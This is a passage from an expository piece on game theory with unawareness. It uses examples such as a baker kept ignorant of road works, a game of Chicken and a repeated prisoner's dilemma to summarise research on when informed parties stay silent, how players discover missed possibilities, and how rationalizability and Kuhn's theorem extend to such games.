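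Schipper and Woo modelled campaigns of this kind, with candidates who know a lot about individual voters and can send each of them different messages. According to Heifetz and colleagues, Schipper and Woo found that when candidates compete and target their messages, the election results are the same as if voters were aware of every issue and knew every candidate's position. Competition is necessary for this result when voters are unaware of some issues, but not when they are only uncertain about the candidates' positions. The 2021 paper adds that negative campaigning and the voters' own reasoning also matter, so the result may not hold for voters who don't ask why a candidate has kept quiet.

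If the normal predictor tells Alice about the crazy type but not the bluffer, a rival informant with opposing interests could help her by telling her about the bluffer. But if the crazy type is the only possibility she has missed, more information won't help her against the normal predictor, because she yields to him even when she knows everything.

### Who loses by silence, and who by hearing

A story from Feinberg has the same structure as the concert, except that the informed party never has a reason to speak. A baker has agreed to deliver to a café on Monday. The delivery is worth 1 to her and 2 to the café owner. That morning the owner sees unexpected road works, which give the delivery a 50% chance of failing. The baker lives on the other side of town and has not thought of road works.

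If he says nothing, the baker sets out as planned. If the delivery arrives, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If it fails, she has to bake again and gets −1, and he gets −2. Each averages 0. If he tells her, she can use a clause in their contract that lets her deliver on Tuesday at Monday's price when something unforeseen happens. She then gets 3 and he gets −2. He therefore keeps quiet, and she loses an average of 3 by not knowing.

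In Chicken, Alice loses 1 to the normal predictor by becoming aware, while Colin and the baker lose by remaining unaware, because awareness would let Colin go to a better concert and the baker use the clause. Either action would leave the informed party worse off. Alice learns only that a dare may come from someone who will not stop. This gives her a reason to yield to every dare, which benefits the normal predictor. We can therefore expect an informed party to speak if the other's best response to the news benefits it, and otherwise to keep quiet.

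Keeping quiet can also benefit both sides. Feinberg describes two people who play the prisoner's dilemma ten times. In each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each knows that defecting is possible but believes that the other has never thought of it. Defecting would reveal the possibility, much as the normal predictor's dare makes Alice think of the crazy type, and both would then defect in every later round. So each cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, expecting a total of 21, but gets 18 because the other defects then too. If each instead knows that the other has thought of defecting, but believes that the other takes them to be unaware of it, they still cooperate for eight rounds. If the possibility were common knowledge, so that each knew the other knew of it, and so on without end, we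 would expect them to defect in every round and get nothing.

In *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, Zhao finds that the more an investor is unaware of, the more projects she tends to leave to an expert's discretion, which gives the expert a stronger reason to keep her unaware. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) consider a principal who designs a menu of contracts without having thought of all the costs an agent might have. If she has missed only lower costs, no agent tells her about them. Agents with low costs gain nothing by revealing how cheaply someone could do the work, and the others have no reason to make her expect it.

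### Suspecting that something is missing

Colin and the baker might protect themselves if they suspected that they had missed something. Heifetz and colleagues illustrate this kind of suspicion with a doctoral student who has two possible dissertation topics. His professor, who wants the same outcome as he does, recommends a book. The student doesn't know which topics the book contains, but he expects to find something, so he reads it and discovers a much better topic. Until he reads the book, the model represents what he might find as a placeholder, to which he assigns a payoff.

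*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* uses similar placeholders, which it calls virtual moves. It compares them to how a chess program looks ahead a certain number of moves and then estimates the value of the position it has reached. The paper suggests that a country at war might seek peace because it believes the enemy has some weapon it can't imagine.

A placeholder can give someone a reason to ask questions, wait or buy broader insurance, but they still have to assign it a payoff without knowing what it stands for. Suspicion also helps less when the informed party has opposing interests. The café owner, unlike the professor who is glad to recommend a book, would rather the baker didn't ask about the roads.

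### After the discovery

People who play the same game repeatedly may discover possibilities they had missed. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), the full version of *Self-confirming Games*, Schipper argues that such discoveries undermine the usual idea of equilibrium, in which players have settled into behaviour they have learned to expect from each other. If playing a game once changes how a player sees it, the players never face that game again. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying".

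He proves that every finite game with unawareness has a process of rational play and discovery that ends in a version of the game where nobody discovers anything further. That version has an equilibrium in which the players' experience never contradicts their beliefs. The players may not have discovered everything by then, and they may still understand the game differently from one another.

How long someone remains unaware depends on what they learn as the game is played. Colin might learn nothing about the Mozart concert from an evening at the Bach concert, so Rowena could keep the secret indefinitely. An owner who is unaware of a possible damage of 9 will almost certainly discover it in the first year of her policy, but one who is unaware of a damage of 900 with a probability of 1% a year has an even chance of going 69 years without it.

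Discovering a possibility ends the losses that come from not being told about it. A baker who has lost a delivery to road works, for example, can check the roads next time. In Chicken, discovery causes losses instead. Once the first dare makes Alice aware of the crazy type, she yields to normal predictors as well as crazy ones in every later game, as long as she thinks more than a tenth of her opponents are crazy.

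Schipper assumes that players care only about the current round. This keeps the theory manageable but leaves out an insurer who keeps a risk secret to protect future premiums, or a predictor who dares once in order to change how Alice plays for years afterward.

Because awareness can change during play, researchers in this field often replace equilibrium with rationalizability, which covers what players could do if they are rational, expect the others to be rational, and so on. The basic version allows some careless behaviour. For example, a player may reveal an option that would be disastrous for her if her opponent took it, because she is certain that he won't. Prudent rationalizability, the version in Heifetz and colleagues' 2021 paper, requires her to assign some probability to everything he could still reasonably do. For Ozbay's announcer, it predicts the same behaviour as Ozbay's equilibrium.

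In the 2026 revision of his paper, Schipper shows that repeatedly crossing out strategies that are worse than others, as in ordinary games, gives the results of both versions. But if a strategy is unreasonable for someone with a smaller tree, players with larger trees must cross it out too, because they know that the less aware player will not use it. This is how Rowena can predict what an unaware Colin will do. Schipper also rejects a 2021 conjecture that the outcomes of prudent play always lie among those that the basic version allows.

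In an ordinary game, a player who remembers everything can get the same results by drawing a complete plan at random before play or by making a separate random choice at each move. An unaware player can't draw from all the complete plans, because some of them cover situations she has not thought of. Foo and Schipper (2026) prove in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that separate choices can still reproduce the results of any random draw of plans, provided that players remember what they knew and did, never lose awareness, and don't invent false pasts to explain how they got where they are. So an Alice who has not thought of the crazy type can wait to choose at random until she sees a dare, although this deters the normal predictor only if he doesn't foresee the result.
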